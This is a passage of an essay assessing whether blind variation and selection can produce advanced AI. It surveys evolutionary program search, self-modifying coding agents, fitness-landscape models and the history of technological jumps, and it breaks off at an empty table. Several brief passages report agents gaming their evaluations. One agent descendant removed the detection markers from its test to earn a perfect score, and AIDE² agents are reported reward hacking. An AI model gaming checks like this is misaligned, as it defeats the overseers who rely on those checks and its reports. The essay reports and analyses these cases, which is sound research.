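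The winning program used several techniques that people already knew, such as adding noise to the input and combining the weights from different stages of training. Selection also adapted the programs to their training conditions. All 30 runs evolved a learning rate that fell over time when training was short, compared with 3 of 30 when it was longer.

Selection accounts for most of the result, since the search used no language model and its mutations were random. But people had chosen the operations, divided the programs into three functions and devised small tasks that were quick to score. They also tuned the winner's numerical constants before the final test. The search could not represent convolution, a standard technique for images, and it would have had to discover each layer of a deeper network separately. It used a lot of computation to improve slightly on a kind of network that researchers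 had been training since the 1980s.

### Language models as the source of changes

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind announced in 2023, replaced random mutation with a language model. The model read some of the best programs so far and wrote a new one, and an automatic test determined whether it was kept. In its best-known result, FunSearch wrote a program that constructs a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The largest set known before then had 496. The search took on the order of a million samples from the model, far fewer than the trillions of candidates in AutoML-Zero, although the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

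AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies the same idea to longer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve's language model as the source of variation and its evaluator as the fitness function. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person first supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that automatically scores any program. AlphaEvolve then gives the language model a prompt and some earlier programs, runs the code the model returns, and stores the correct programs with the highest scores.

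AlphaEvolve can keep several populations, or "islands", that evolve mostly apart, so that its store of programs doesn't fill with near-copies of one program. Another method, MAP-Elites, sorts programs into boxes by features such as length and keeps the best in each box, so a short program doesn't have to beat a long one to be kept.

Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method based on a 1969 algorithm. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists more practical uses, including scheduling in data centres and designing hardware circuits. In the company's own tests, AlphaEvolve did worse when researchers removed the evolutionary loop or used only a smaller language model, so both the language model's proposals and the selection among them contributed.

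People also contributed a good deal. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve put significant effort over many months into finding the goals and constraints that would steer it towards valid solutions. They often worked out the details of what they wanted only after early runs had produced something else. Counts of programs or computing time don't include this effort. The software itself seems easier to reproduce. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system that can run on open-weight models, matched or beat the results reported for AlphaEvolve on five of nine benchmarks.

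A rising score doesn't show how such a system makes progress. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of four similar systems on 16 mathematical and programming tasks, with five language models proposing the changes. In a typical run, the chain of parents from the best program back to the starting one was four links long on the programming tasks and six on the mathematical ones, so most of the run's 100 rounds added nothing to that chain.

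That is much less cumulative selection than the word "evolution" suggests. The language models could make a large change in one edit, so they needed few generations. They also wasted effort. About 30% of the lines they added were identical to lines that an earlier edit had deleted, and the most common type of edit merely adjusted numerical settings. Edits that changed a program's structure or made it more efficient were more likely to raise the score. (Edits that brought in outside software libraries appeared to help too, but that was the one category in which the language model that classified the edits failed to agree reliably with a human checker.)

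Pelleriti and colleagues also tested whether the gains on some programming contests held up on hidden tests. On one problem, the program one system selected gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while another system's program lost 1,610 despite having improved on the visible ones. Selection improves whatever the evaluator measures, even when the language model writes sensible code. They also cite work by Gideoni and colleagues in which simple baselines matched elaborate evolutionary systems, another reason to doubt that evolution explains most of the progress in every case.

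### Agents that rewrite their own code

An AI agent is a language model plus the code that gives it tools, instructions and a memory. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues had coding agents rewrite this code while the model's weights stayed fixed. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the researchers tested each change instead.

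The experiment began with one simple agent that could run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examined records of its failures, proposed a new feature and added it to its code. The resulting agent joined the archive as long as it could still edit software, even if it scored worse than its parent.

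After 80 rounds, the coding agents solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, up from 20% at the start. The run took about two weeks and used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to power the agents. On another test, Polyglot, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. Selection typically produces this kind of gap because it favours designs that suit the particular tasks, or that got lucky on them, as well as designs that are better in general.

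The researchers then removed one part at a time:

- **Without self-modification**, the original agent wrote every change, so improved agents could not use their new abilities to make further improvements. Progress was good at first but soon tapered off.
- **Without the archive**, each change built on the latest working agent. A bad change therefore handicapped everything that came after it.

Both versions did worse than the full system on both benchmarks. The first comparison suggests that better proposers make better proposals, which is hard to explain if selection alone produces the gains. The second shows that it helps to be able to return to earlier agents. The best agent's ancestry included two drops in performance, so a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded that lineage. But this second comparison exaggerates the value of keeping weak ancestors, because the version without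 an archive always built on its latest agent, when it could have built on its best so far.

Language models produced the diagnoses and the code, including a tool for replacing exact passages of text and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and picks the best. Selection determined which of these ideas later designs built on. The gains partly carried over to other models, but their size varied a great deal. The same evolved code raised the score from 19% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 23% to 33% with OpenAI's o3-mini.

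Selection could also reward cheating. In a related test described by Lo and Zhao, an agent was supposed to stop falsely claiming to have used tools. One descendant earned a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect these claims.

Later systems change how the search chooses parents or how it modifies them. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by the success of its whole line of descendants as well as by its own score. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified.

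One of the most thorough tests so far comes from Weco AI, a company that develops research agents. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built AIDE², a system for improving an agent that solves AI engineering problems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote new versions of the agent's code. Each version then worked on a set of problems using Google's cheaper Gemini 3 Flash and a fixed budget, so it couldn't score higher by spending more. The agent had access to one set of scores as it worked, but the system selected agents using a separate, hidden set.

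In eight days, Opus 4.7 proposed 99 new versions of the agent, and seven of them became the best so far. The agent's average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two more runs accepted only two and four changes. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks not used in the selection, so the gain was probably not just luck or overfitting.

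The agents also became less prone to reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing what the task was meant to achieve. On a separate type of task, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent. Srikanth and colleagues note that they did not select for this directly. But selection favored it indirectly to some extent, because an agent that games the scores it can see tends to do badly on hidden ones.

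AIDE² is weaker evidence that improving an agent makes it better at finding further improvements. The engineers' agent, running on Opus 4.7, proposed all the changes in the main run, so that run shows only that a capable proposer and a good test can improve an agent's code. When Srikanth and colleagues had one of the new agents propose the changes, it also found improvements, but the results were too noisy, and further runs too expensive, to tell whether it was a better proposer.

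### Is evolution the wrong analogy?

Steven Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, written in 2021 before most of these systems existed, argued that people are unlikely to create artificial general intelligence (AGI) the way evolution created brains. The view it opposed makes three claims: an automated "outer" search finds an "inner" algorithm; the search does most of the design, so the programmers have little idea how the result works; and the inner algorithm is the AGI by itself, so the search doesn't need to continue while the algorithm runs. Byrnes accepted that any two of these claims might be true of AGI but doubted that all three would be.

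He preferred to compare the genome to the code that engineers write, so in his analogy engineers take the place of evolution. Training then corresponds to learning during a person's life, and the trained model corresponds to how an adult thinks.

Byrnes supported this partly with the history of technology. The Wright brothers borrowed ideas from soaring birds, but they did not breed aircraft over many generations. They used what he calls the usual engineering approach: studying how things work, using the available tools, and trial and error. He added that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm, while automated search had at most adjusted some of the settings.

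Byrnes also explained this pattern by arguing that automated search works best for programs that need little computing power and are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run on a supercomputer, which makes it impractical to test millions of them, and they rest on a few simple principles that people can work out. He also expected an intelligence that emerged from a search as one tangled black box to run many orders of magnitude slower than a designed one, since neither programmers nor their software tools could optimise it.

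AutoML-Zero is an exception to his historical claim, because its search produced learning algorithms from basic operations. But he had allowed for exceptions and said that none had led to leading results, and AutoML-Zero hasn't either.

The success of language models is a more serious problem for Byrnes, whose definition of an outer search includes gradient descent. He granted that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, could "sort of" learn from what it was reading while its weights stayed fixed, but he doubted that this kind of learning would be enough for AGI. Today's models write software and solve difficult mathematical problems with fixed weights, and engineers usually can't tell from the weights how they do it. Whether or not such models lead to AGI, they are closer to the picture he rejected than he expected. Their success doesn't support the strong claim, because people designed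 the learning algorithm and gradient descent is directed.

The other reply is that language models have changed what evolutionary search can do. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* traces the idea to Lehman and colleagues, who used models trained on code as "intelligent mutation operators". This answers much of Byrnes's argument about how much computation the search would need. Nobody can test a trillion learning algorithms that each take days to run, but a company might test a hundred. The resulting programs are also readable, so they need not be the slow, tangled black boxes he expected.

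But under this reply, the search no longer does the design, which was the part of the evolutionary picture that mattered most to him. When a language model reads the records of a failure, suggests a cause and writes a fix for testing, it follows the usual engineering approach. The lead designer is a program instead of a person, and selection checks its work.

### Selection without a capable proposer

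No experiment covered here produced capable AI by selection without a capable person or model to propose the changes. AutoML-Zero came closest to doing without one, and it produced small image classifiers. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² got further with far fewer candidates, but each began with a language model that could already write programs. Those models learned to program through gradient descent on human-written text, in networks that people had designed. Selection among training methods probably helped, but researchers had reasons for proposing those methods.

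Biological evolution is the only known case of blind variation and selection producing high intelligence, and it took vastly more time and material than the AI experiments. Those experiments can't rule out the same result in a computer, but they make the strong claim look like a poor forecast, because anyone able to pay for an enormous blind search could get much more from the same computers by using a language model to propose the changes.

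These results also suggest that selection helps even when the proposer is good. Seven of the changes Opus 4.7 proposed became the best so far and 92 did not, and nobody would have known which to keep without testing them. In the DGM experiment, progress suffered when the system could not undo a bad change by returning to an earlier agent.

Advanced AI could still arrive "even if nobody understands how it works", as part of the strong claim holds, because a program that proposes good changes might make it unnecessary for any person to understand them. The weak claim assumes that progress stalls when human engineers run out of ideas, but it could then continue for as long as programs kept proposing good changes.

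## Whether small steps can reach advanced designs

Besides a good source of new designs, such as an engineer or a language model, the argument needs a path of useful small steps from today's systems to advanced AI (Premise 4). Biologists study the same problem with fitness landscapes, in which neighbouring designs differ by one small change and height represents success. A climber who accepts only improvements will reach the top of a landscape with a single smooth hill, but will probably stop on a low peak if there are many.

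*The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* (Parks, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to two biologists working around 1930. Ronald Fisher's landscape had one smooth peak, while Sewall Wright's could have many.

### Fisher's model

Fisher described an organism by its measurable traits and assumed that one combination of them is best. The organism is then a point at distance z from the optimum. A mutation moves it a distance r in a random direction, changing every trait at once.

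Suppose a design at distance z from the optimum takes a step of length r. Let a be the step's alignment with the direction of the optimum, which is 1 for a step straight towards it and 0 for a step at right angles. After the step, the squared distance to the optimum is z² − 2zra + r². The step is an improvement if this is less than z², so a must be greater than r/(2z). A long step must therefore be better aligned than a short one, because it can overshoot.

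With n traits, as with n parameters, the alignment of a random step roughly follows a bell curve and is typically about 1/√n in size. The chance that the step helps is therefore about 1 − Φ(x), where x = r√n/(2z), r is the length of the step, z is the distance to the optimum, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For an organism with 100 traits and a step one-tenth as long as the distance to the optimum, x = 0.1 × 10/2 = 0.5. Since Φ(0.5) is about 0.69, the step has about a 31% chance of helping.

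| Step length, as a share of the distance to the optimum | Chance that the step helps | Average gain per try, as a share of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 46% | 0.07% |
| 10% | 31% | 0.20% |
| 20% | 16% | 0.17% |
| 40% | 2% | 0.03% |

The last column counts failed steps as zero, since selection discards them.

Fisher concluded that adaptation consists of a great many tiny changes. But in the table, the smallest steps succeed most often and gain little when they do. The average gain in this example is greatest when steps are about 12% of the distance, and about 27% of those succeed. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* (Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues, 2019) describes two later corrections to Fisher's conclusion. Motoo Kimura pointed out that populations often lose slightly helpful mutations by chance, and calculated that steps of intermediate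 size contribute most. H. Allen Orr found that successive steps shrink by a roughly constant proportion, so adaptation starts with a few large improvements and continues with many small ones.

Orr also found a "cost of complexity", in which the rate of adaptation falls at least in proportion to the number of traits. It falls less if each mutation affects only a few traits. These results apply to a fixed optimum. *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* finds that more complex organisms take larger steps when the optimum moves, but smaller steps when it is fixed. Designers who sell to a market usually have a moving optimum, because customers' expectations rise as rival products improve.

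Small steps do better in Fisher's model only because the steps are in random directions. Someone who knew the right direction could take a step of 10% and gain 10%, about 50 times the average gain from a random step of that length. The model also can't be used to test premise 4, because it assumes a landscape with one smooth hill, where a path of improvements leads from every point to the top.

### Parts that depend on one another

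In 1987, Stuart Kauffman and a colleague introduced the NK model, in which such a path may not exist. A design has N parts, each with two possible settings. The contribution of each part to the design's success depends on its own setting and on the settings of K other parts. The modeller draws all these contributions at random, and the fitness of the design is their average:

F = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N)/N.

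The smallest case with any interaction has two parts that affect each other, so N = 2 and K = 1. Suppose the parts are a computer's chip and its program, and the contributions are as follows.

| Chip | Program | Chip's contribution | Program's contribution | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| New | Old | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Old | New | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| New | New | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

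Replacing both parts would raise fitness from 0.6 to 0.8, but replacing either one alone lowers it. The old pair is therefore a local optimum, and a firm that changes one part at a time and keeps only improvements will never replace it. Biologists call this pattern reciprocal sign epistasis. Nichol and colleagues report a proof that a landscape can have more than one peak only if this pattern occurs somewhere in it.

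If K were 0, the new chip would contribute the same amount with either program, so it would be an improvement with both or with neither, and the landscape would have one peak. If K is N − 1, every part affects every other. Changing one part then changes all the contributions, so the fitness of one design gives no information about that of its neighbours. Each design has N neighbours and a 1/(N + 1) chance of being better than all of them, so the average number of local optima is 2^N/(N + 1), or about 93 for 10 parts, 50,000 for 20 parts and 10^28 for 100 parts.

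Most real landscapes probably lie between these extremes. Nichol and colleagues describe an experiment by Weinreich and others on five mutations that affect the resistance of the bacterium *E. coli* to an antibiotic. The mutations can occur in 120 orders, but resistance rises at every step in only 18 of them. Selection could therefore accumulate all five mutations, but only by a small share of the routes. Of 15 other landscapes, measured with different drugs, 14 had more than one peak.

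These experiments cover a tiny part of biology, because measuring every combination of L mutations requires 2^L strains. By 2014, biologists had published fewer than 20 such studies, and the largest covered eight mutations. A mutation that nobody measured may also provide a route round a valley between two peaks. Engineers often create such routes on purpose. In the chip example, they could write a translator that runs the old program on the new chip with a fitness of, say, 0.65. The firm could then add the translator, replace the chip and finally replace the program. Only the second and third changes need to improve the computer, as long as adding the translator does no harm before the chip is replaced.

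Engineers can also replace both parts at once if they expect the new pair to work. Kauffman's model is therefore more of a problem for the strong claim than the weak one. The interactions in the model are also random, whereas engineers choose many of theirs and try to keep them manageable.

### Rewards for simpler functions

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) tested how much the intermediate steps matter. They used Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for running time. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could reproduce but could not do any logic.

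Programs received extra running time for performing logical operations on strings of ones and zeros. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings and marks the positions where they match. Only one of the 26 available instructions, NAND, performs any logic, and EQU requires at least five uses of it. The simplest operations doubled a program's running time, harder ones multiplied it by 4, 8 or 16, and EQU multiplied it by 32.

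| Operations that the researchers rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler ones | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row produced 21.5 million different programs on average, compared with 12.2 million in the first row, because their members stayed shorter and reproduced faster. A lack of variation therefore does not explain their failure. Without rewards for simpler operations, selection did not favor keeping the parts from which EQU could be built.

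No single simpler operation was essential, however. The middle row combines 36 versions of the experiment, each leaving out a different simpler operation or pair of them, and EQU evolved at least once in every version. The difference between 46% in the first row and 34% in the middle row could also be due to chance (p = 0.08).

Lenski and colleagues traced one successful line of descent mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 improved the program, 48 made no difference and 18 made it worse. The step just before EQU destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and more than halved its fitness. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first program that could perform EQU, the program could no longer perform it. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier.

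Premise 4 is slightly too strict even for blind selection, since a lineage can survive a harmful step if a very good one follows soon. This happened in Avida, but only by luck, because just two programs carried the damaging mutation before one of their offspring produced EQU. The best agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment also had ancestors that scored worse than their parents, but the archive kept those ancestors from being discarded.

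A critic could say that the researchers guaranteed success by rewarding a convenient series of simpler operations. They reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps, and that the experiment confirms this. That is a fair answer in biology, but the result applies to AI only if customers or funders reward a suitable series of abilities, and the experiment can't show whether they do. Even with every reward in place, 27 of the 50 populations had not evolved EQU when the experiment ended.

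### How competition can hide a step

Richard Lenski also started the best-known experiment on evolution in living bacteria. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) reports that the experiment began in 1988 with twelve identical populations of *E. coli*. The bacteria live on a small amount of glucose in a liquid that also contains plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. After about 15 years and 31,500 generations, bacteria that could use citrate appeared in one population, and by 33,000 generations their descendants dominated it. None of the other eleven populations has evolved this ability.

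*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) examines why the bacteria took so long to evolve the ability to use citrate when oxygen is present. *E. coli* already has a gene for importing citrate, but keeps it switched off in those conditions. The first key mutation duplicated the gene and put the copy next to a switch that is active in the presence of oxygen. This gave the bacteria only a weak ability to use citrate. A later mutation let them recover a substance they lose while importing citrate, and they could then use all the citrate available.

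The researchers inserted an activated copy of the gene into the original ancestor and into 23 strains that had evolved before citrate use appeared. They grew each modified strain together with a matching unmodified one to see which multiplied faster. The change gave the ancestor an advantage of about 1%, though the evidence for any advantage was fairly weak. In the strain where the mutation arose, the advantage was just over 2%. But in 11 of the 23 other strains it was harmful, and in five of those it reduced fitness by more than 20%.

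The first step towards using citrate was probably useful from the start, but other mutations improved glucose use by much more, and bacteria with those mutations took over. Suppose one mutation gives an advantage of 1% and another gives 10%, and they start equally common in different cells. After 100 generations, cells with the second mutation will outnumber cells with the first by about 5,000 to one. Some of the winning mutations then made the citrate step harmful. Citrate use could evolve only after later mutations had made that step useful again and the other improvements had slowed down.

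This is a serious difficulty for premise 3 as well as premise 4. A useful step can be available and still disappear because competitors have found something better in the short run. A company might drop a promising new kind of AI for the same reason, if its engineers can raise sales faster by refining the current kind.

Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute the usual view that citrate use depended on a rare sequence of earlier mutations. They grew a different strain, *E. coli* K-12, with citrate as its only carbon source, and it evolved citrate use within 12 to 100 generations. It also did so within a week or two when they followed Lenski's procedure but moved the bacteria to fresh liquid weekly instead of daily, which gave citrate users longer to benefit. They attribute the long delay in Lenski's experiment to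 the daily transfers and to a broken gene in his strain, which meant it needed an additional mutation. They estimate that one cell in about 10^14 would have both mutations, and the population had produced about 10^14 cells by the time citrate use evolved.

The estimate is less persuasive than the experiments, because it multiplies the two mutation rates as if both mutations had to occur together, although one came well before the other. It also doesn't explain why the first mutation harmed nearly half the strains that Leon and colleagues tested. But Minnich and Hovde's experiments show that the same ability can be easy or hard to evolve, depending on the starting design and on how steadily the environment rewards it. The parallel question for AI is whether anyone pays for early, weak versions of a new ability long enough for it to improve.

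### When the goal points the wrong way

People who direct a search can deliberately reward intermediate steps, but they have to recognise them first. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley study "deceptive" problems, in which the obvious method, rewarding whatever comes closest to the goal, leads the search away from the solution. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) explains that the stepping stones to a goal often do not improve the score and may even lower it.

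A standard example is a simulated robot steered through a maze by a small neural network. An evolutionary algorithm varies and selects the networks. If the algorithm rewards robots for finishing near the exit, it will favour those that enter a dead end beside the exit. To leave the dead end, a robot would have to move away from the exit for a while, which would lower its score.

The algorithm in Lehman and Stanley (2011), *Abandoning Objectives*, ignores the maze's exit and rewards robots for doing something new. A robot's score is the average distance from where it finishes to the nearest places where other robots have finished, including some from earlier generations. Once a few robots have finished in a dead end, later robots score better by going elsewhere. This method, called novelty search, did significantly better than rewarding closeness to the goal, both in the maze and in teaching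 a simulated two-legged robot to walk.

*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) compared the methods on harder mazes, with 100 runs of each. In the most deceptive maze, searching for the exit and random search both failed every time. Novelty search succeeded 48 times. Surprise search, a related method that rewards robots for deviating from the positions expected from the recent trend, succeeded 67 times.

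These experiments show that a direct search can fail even when a path exists. They are weaker evidence that ignoring the goal is a good policy in general. A maze has a limited number of places, so a search for new ones eventually reaches the exit. A design with 100 two-way choices has about 10^30 versions, nearly all of them useless, and novelty search could keep trying useless ones indefinitely. The researchers also chose to judge the novelty of a robot's behaviour by its final position, which was itself a useful hint. A search that counted every new pattern of wheel movements as new behaviour might have done much worse.

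Still, firms that try to give customers more of what they already want are searching in the way that failed in the hard mazes. They do well when each step toward an advanced design also gives customers more of what they want, but they may never try the less appealing designs that some advanced designs depend on.

### How connections slow improvement

Even when no dead end stops progress, interaction among parts can make it very slow. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, modelled a technology with many components, each of which affects its own cost and the costs of d − 1 others. In each attempt at innovation, the innovator picks a component at random, draws new costs for it and the components it affects, and keeps the new costs if their total is lower than before.

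Take a single component whose cost c lies between 0 and 1. A random new cost is lower than c with probability c, and if it is lower, the average saving is c/2. Each attempt therefore reduces the cost by about c²/2 on average, and the cost after t attempts is roughly proportional to 1/t. If d components change together, all the new costs have to be low at once, and the chance of that is roughly proportional to c^d. The cost then falls as

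c ∝ t^(−α), with α = 1/(γd),

where γ measures how hard it is to improve an individual component. The total number of components does not affect α. If γ is 1, the number of attempts has to grow as follows.

| Components that change together (d) | Attempts needed to halve the cost | Attempts needed to cut the cost to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many | 10 times as many |
| 3 | 8 times as many | 1,000 times as many |
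| 10 | 1,024 times as many | 10 billion times as many |

The middle row resembles the record of many industries, where costs fall by about 20% each time total production doubles. The confirmation is loose because production is an imperfect measure of attempts and γ is hard to measure on its own. McNerney and colleagues proposed testing this properly by comparing the design charts of real technologies with their histories.

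In most technologies, some components have more connections than others. The formula then uses a "design complexity" d* in place of d. Each component can improve when an innovator changes it or any other component that affects it, and the least connected of these offers the best chance. The component whose best chance is worst ends up setting the pace for the whole technology:

d* = the largest value, over all components i, of the smallest d among the components that affect i.

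If many components are equally slow to improve, fluctuations in their progress average out and overall progress is steady. If one component is much slower to improve than the rest, costs barely move for long periods and then drop suddenly when someone improves it. A sudden jump in AI performance would therefore not prove that its developers had stopped working by trial and error.

In McNerney and colleagues' model, progress slows but never stops, because each attempt draws new costs for a whole group of components and some lower combination always exists. The model is more optimistic than Kauffman's in that respect. It assumes random attempts and fixed connections between components, and they accept that an intelligent designer should do better.

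Engineers can reduce the connections themselves by dividing a product into modules with standard interfaces, so that a change in one does not disturb the others. Orr similarly found that organisms adapt faster if each mutation affects few traits. Natural selection can produce modular organisms too. But Watson, Mills and colleagues note in *Evolutionary Connectionism* (2015) that biologists disagree about whether it can systematically make organisms better at evolving in future, since it acts only on present success. An engineer, by contrast, can accept the drawbacks of a modular design today because she expects to change it next year.

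### Chips for games

The history of AI includes an indirect path on which customers paid for nearly every step. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are chips that draw images for video games. A game must calculate the colour of millions of pixels many times a second, and the calculations are similar for every pixel, so chip designers built GPUs to do many of them at once. Gamers paid for each improvement because it made games look better or run more smoothly.

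In the early 2000s, GPU makers let game developers write small programs for the chips, mainly to produce more varied lighting and surfaces. Some scientists then found that they could use GPUs for other work by writing their calculations as drawing operations. In 2007, the GPU company Nvidia released CUDA, software that made this workaround unnecessary.

Training a neural network mostly involves multiplying large grids of numbers, which GPUs happen to do well. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained a network on two gaming GPUs for about six days and entered it in ImageNet, a competition to recognise objects in photographs. The correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 15.3% of pictures, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. Other researchers quickly adopted the approach.

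This is close to what premise 4 describes, since each generation of GPUs paid for itself and nobody had to plan for AI. But GPUs were developed for the games market. In the 1990s, far too few people wanted chips for neural networks to pay for developing anything as powerful as a modern GPU. A company that judged each chip by its value to AI would probably have given up early, like the robot that had to move away from the exit. The process also required understanding. Engineers designed every GPU on purpose, and researchers had to notice that games and neural networks use the same arithmetic.

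### Research without customers

Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1958 with money from the US Navy. Interest in neural networks fell after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the limits of simple perceptrons. It revived in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train networks with several layers. It fell again in the 1990s, when other methods did as well or better on the small datasets then available.

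Neural networks had a few customers during these decades. By the late 1990s, banks were using one developed at AT&T's Bell Labs to read a substantial share of American cheques. But most of the researchers who kept working on them depended on universities and public research money. In 2004, for example, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which gets much of its funding from governments, started a small programme under Hinton that brought the remaining enthusiasts together.

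An ordinary investor would have had trouble justifying this work. The 2012 competition came 26 years after the 1986 paper. An investor who wants 10% a year needs about 12 times her money back after that long. If she thinks the idea has a 5% chance of working, she needs about 240 times her money back when it does. And since researchers publish their methods and anyone can use them, she might capture only 2% of the benefit. The benefit to society would then have to be about 12,000 times what she invested. These percentages are invented, but long waits, likely failure and easy copying are common in basic research, and together they can make a very valuable project a bad investment.

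Academic journals favour new results whether or not anyone can sell them, so academic research resembles novelty search more than most product development does. Researchers still have to compete for grants and posts, and most of them can be wrong about which ideas are promising, as they were about neural networks for much of the 1990s. But a researcher with a permanent post can keep working on an unpopular idea for decades.

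The usual reply is that "the market" includes more than customers. Firms, investors and states pay for research that loses money because they hope to gain from it later or fear that a rival will. Nvidia spent heavily on CUDA for years before many people used it. DeepMind, founded in 2010, relied largely on investors' money until Google bought it in 2014. Governments have paid for computing research since the Second World War partly to stay ahead of other governments. If all this spending counts as competition, then competition sustained the relevant lines of research.

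This reply supports the weak claim, which allows for unprofitable designs, but it gives less support to the idea that a competitive market is enough by itself. Firms can often afford long-term research because they are protected from competition. AT&T built up Bell Labs while it had a regulated telephone monopoly, and Nvidia paid for CUDA with its profits from gaming. DeepMind's investors bet on a field that universities had kept going when it earned little.

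Remembering only the successes of public funding can also exaggerate what it achieved. In the 1980s, the Japanese government spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build intelligent computers based on logic, but few people used the machines. Companies competing in a market might have rightly abandoned that approach sooner.

Without public money, neural networks would probably have arrived later, though nobody can say whether by five years or thirty. It is much less likely that they would never have arrived, because several people discovered the main ingredients independently. Seppo Linnainmaa published the mathematical method behind backpropagation in 1970, Paul Werbos proposed using it for neural networks in the 1970s, and others rediscovered it in the 1980s. Gamers would still have paid for faster chips, and once the chips were cheap, a company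 could have tested an old or rediscovered idea in a few weeks.

Researchers improved neural networks through many modest changes, as premise 4 requires. The problem was that for long periods few customers would have paid for the next change.

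## Whether AI has advanced by small steps or large ones

Premise 4 is that each step towards advanced AI is small compared with the total gain. The record of AI progress can be used to test this, but most of the available figures measure performance, whereas blind search mainly needs the changes in design to be small. A small change to a design can improve performance a lot, and a complete redesign can improve it almost not at all.

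### Two ways to measure a step

The simplest way to measure the size of a step is by its share of the total gain. If a test score rises from 20 to 80 and one new model adds 15 points, that step is a quarter of the gain. The share depends on the period measured, so a step that looks large today will look smaller if progress continues.

A step can also be measured by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated 2020) gives an example. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and an invention now takes it to 800. The increase of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. It took five years, so the invention came 95 years early. AI Impacts called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything longer large.

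The result depends on which trend the researchers draw and what they measure. The Great Eastern, the steamship in Butler's letter, was about 400 years ahead of its time judged by an exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy warships. On a hyperbolic curve, it was only 11 or 13 years ahead. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per kilogram of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in energy per dollar.

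AI Impacts studied 38 trends in 21 areas, choosing technologies that seemed likely to have jumped. In 20 of the trends, it found at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. It counted 88 such jumps, 39 of them large, but the data were often poor and the earlier trend doubtful. Only ten events produced a large jump that clearly broke with the past. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that each of them added more to some measure than another century on the old trend would have. These jumps supplied 14% of the progress in an average trend. Because of how AI Impacts chose its cases, the figure for technology in general is probably lower.

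Jumps were more common in single features than in overall performance. Of 16 trends in product features, such as the height of buildings, 13 had a jump, compared with 2 of 6 trends in how well a product did its main job. This may be because many people were already working on overall performance and had made the easy improvements.

The survey included two cases from AI. Neither the image-recognition network that won ImageNet in 2012 nor any chess program between 1984 and 2018 jumped more than ten years ahead of the earlier trend. For ImageNet, however, the researchers had only two earlier years of results to draw a trend from. A ten-year threshold is also too coarse for language models, which have made most of their progress in less than ten years.

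### Record scores since GPT-4

Epoch AI's July 2026 table of scores on its Capabilities Index allows a finer count. The record rose by 35.5 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 (125.8) to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 (161.3). If every model that beat all earlier ones counts as a step, there were 22 steps, including several pairs of models that came out on the same day. The average step was 1.6 points. These were the three largest:

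| Model | Released | Previous record | New record | Gain | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
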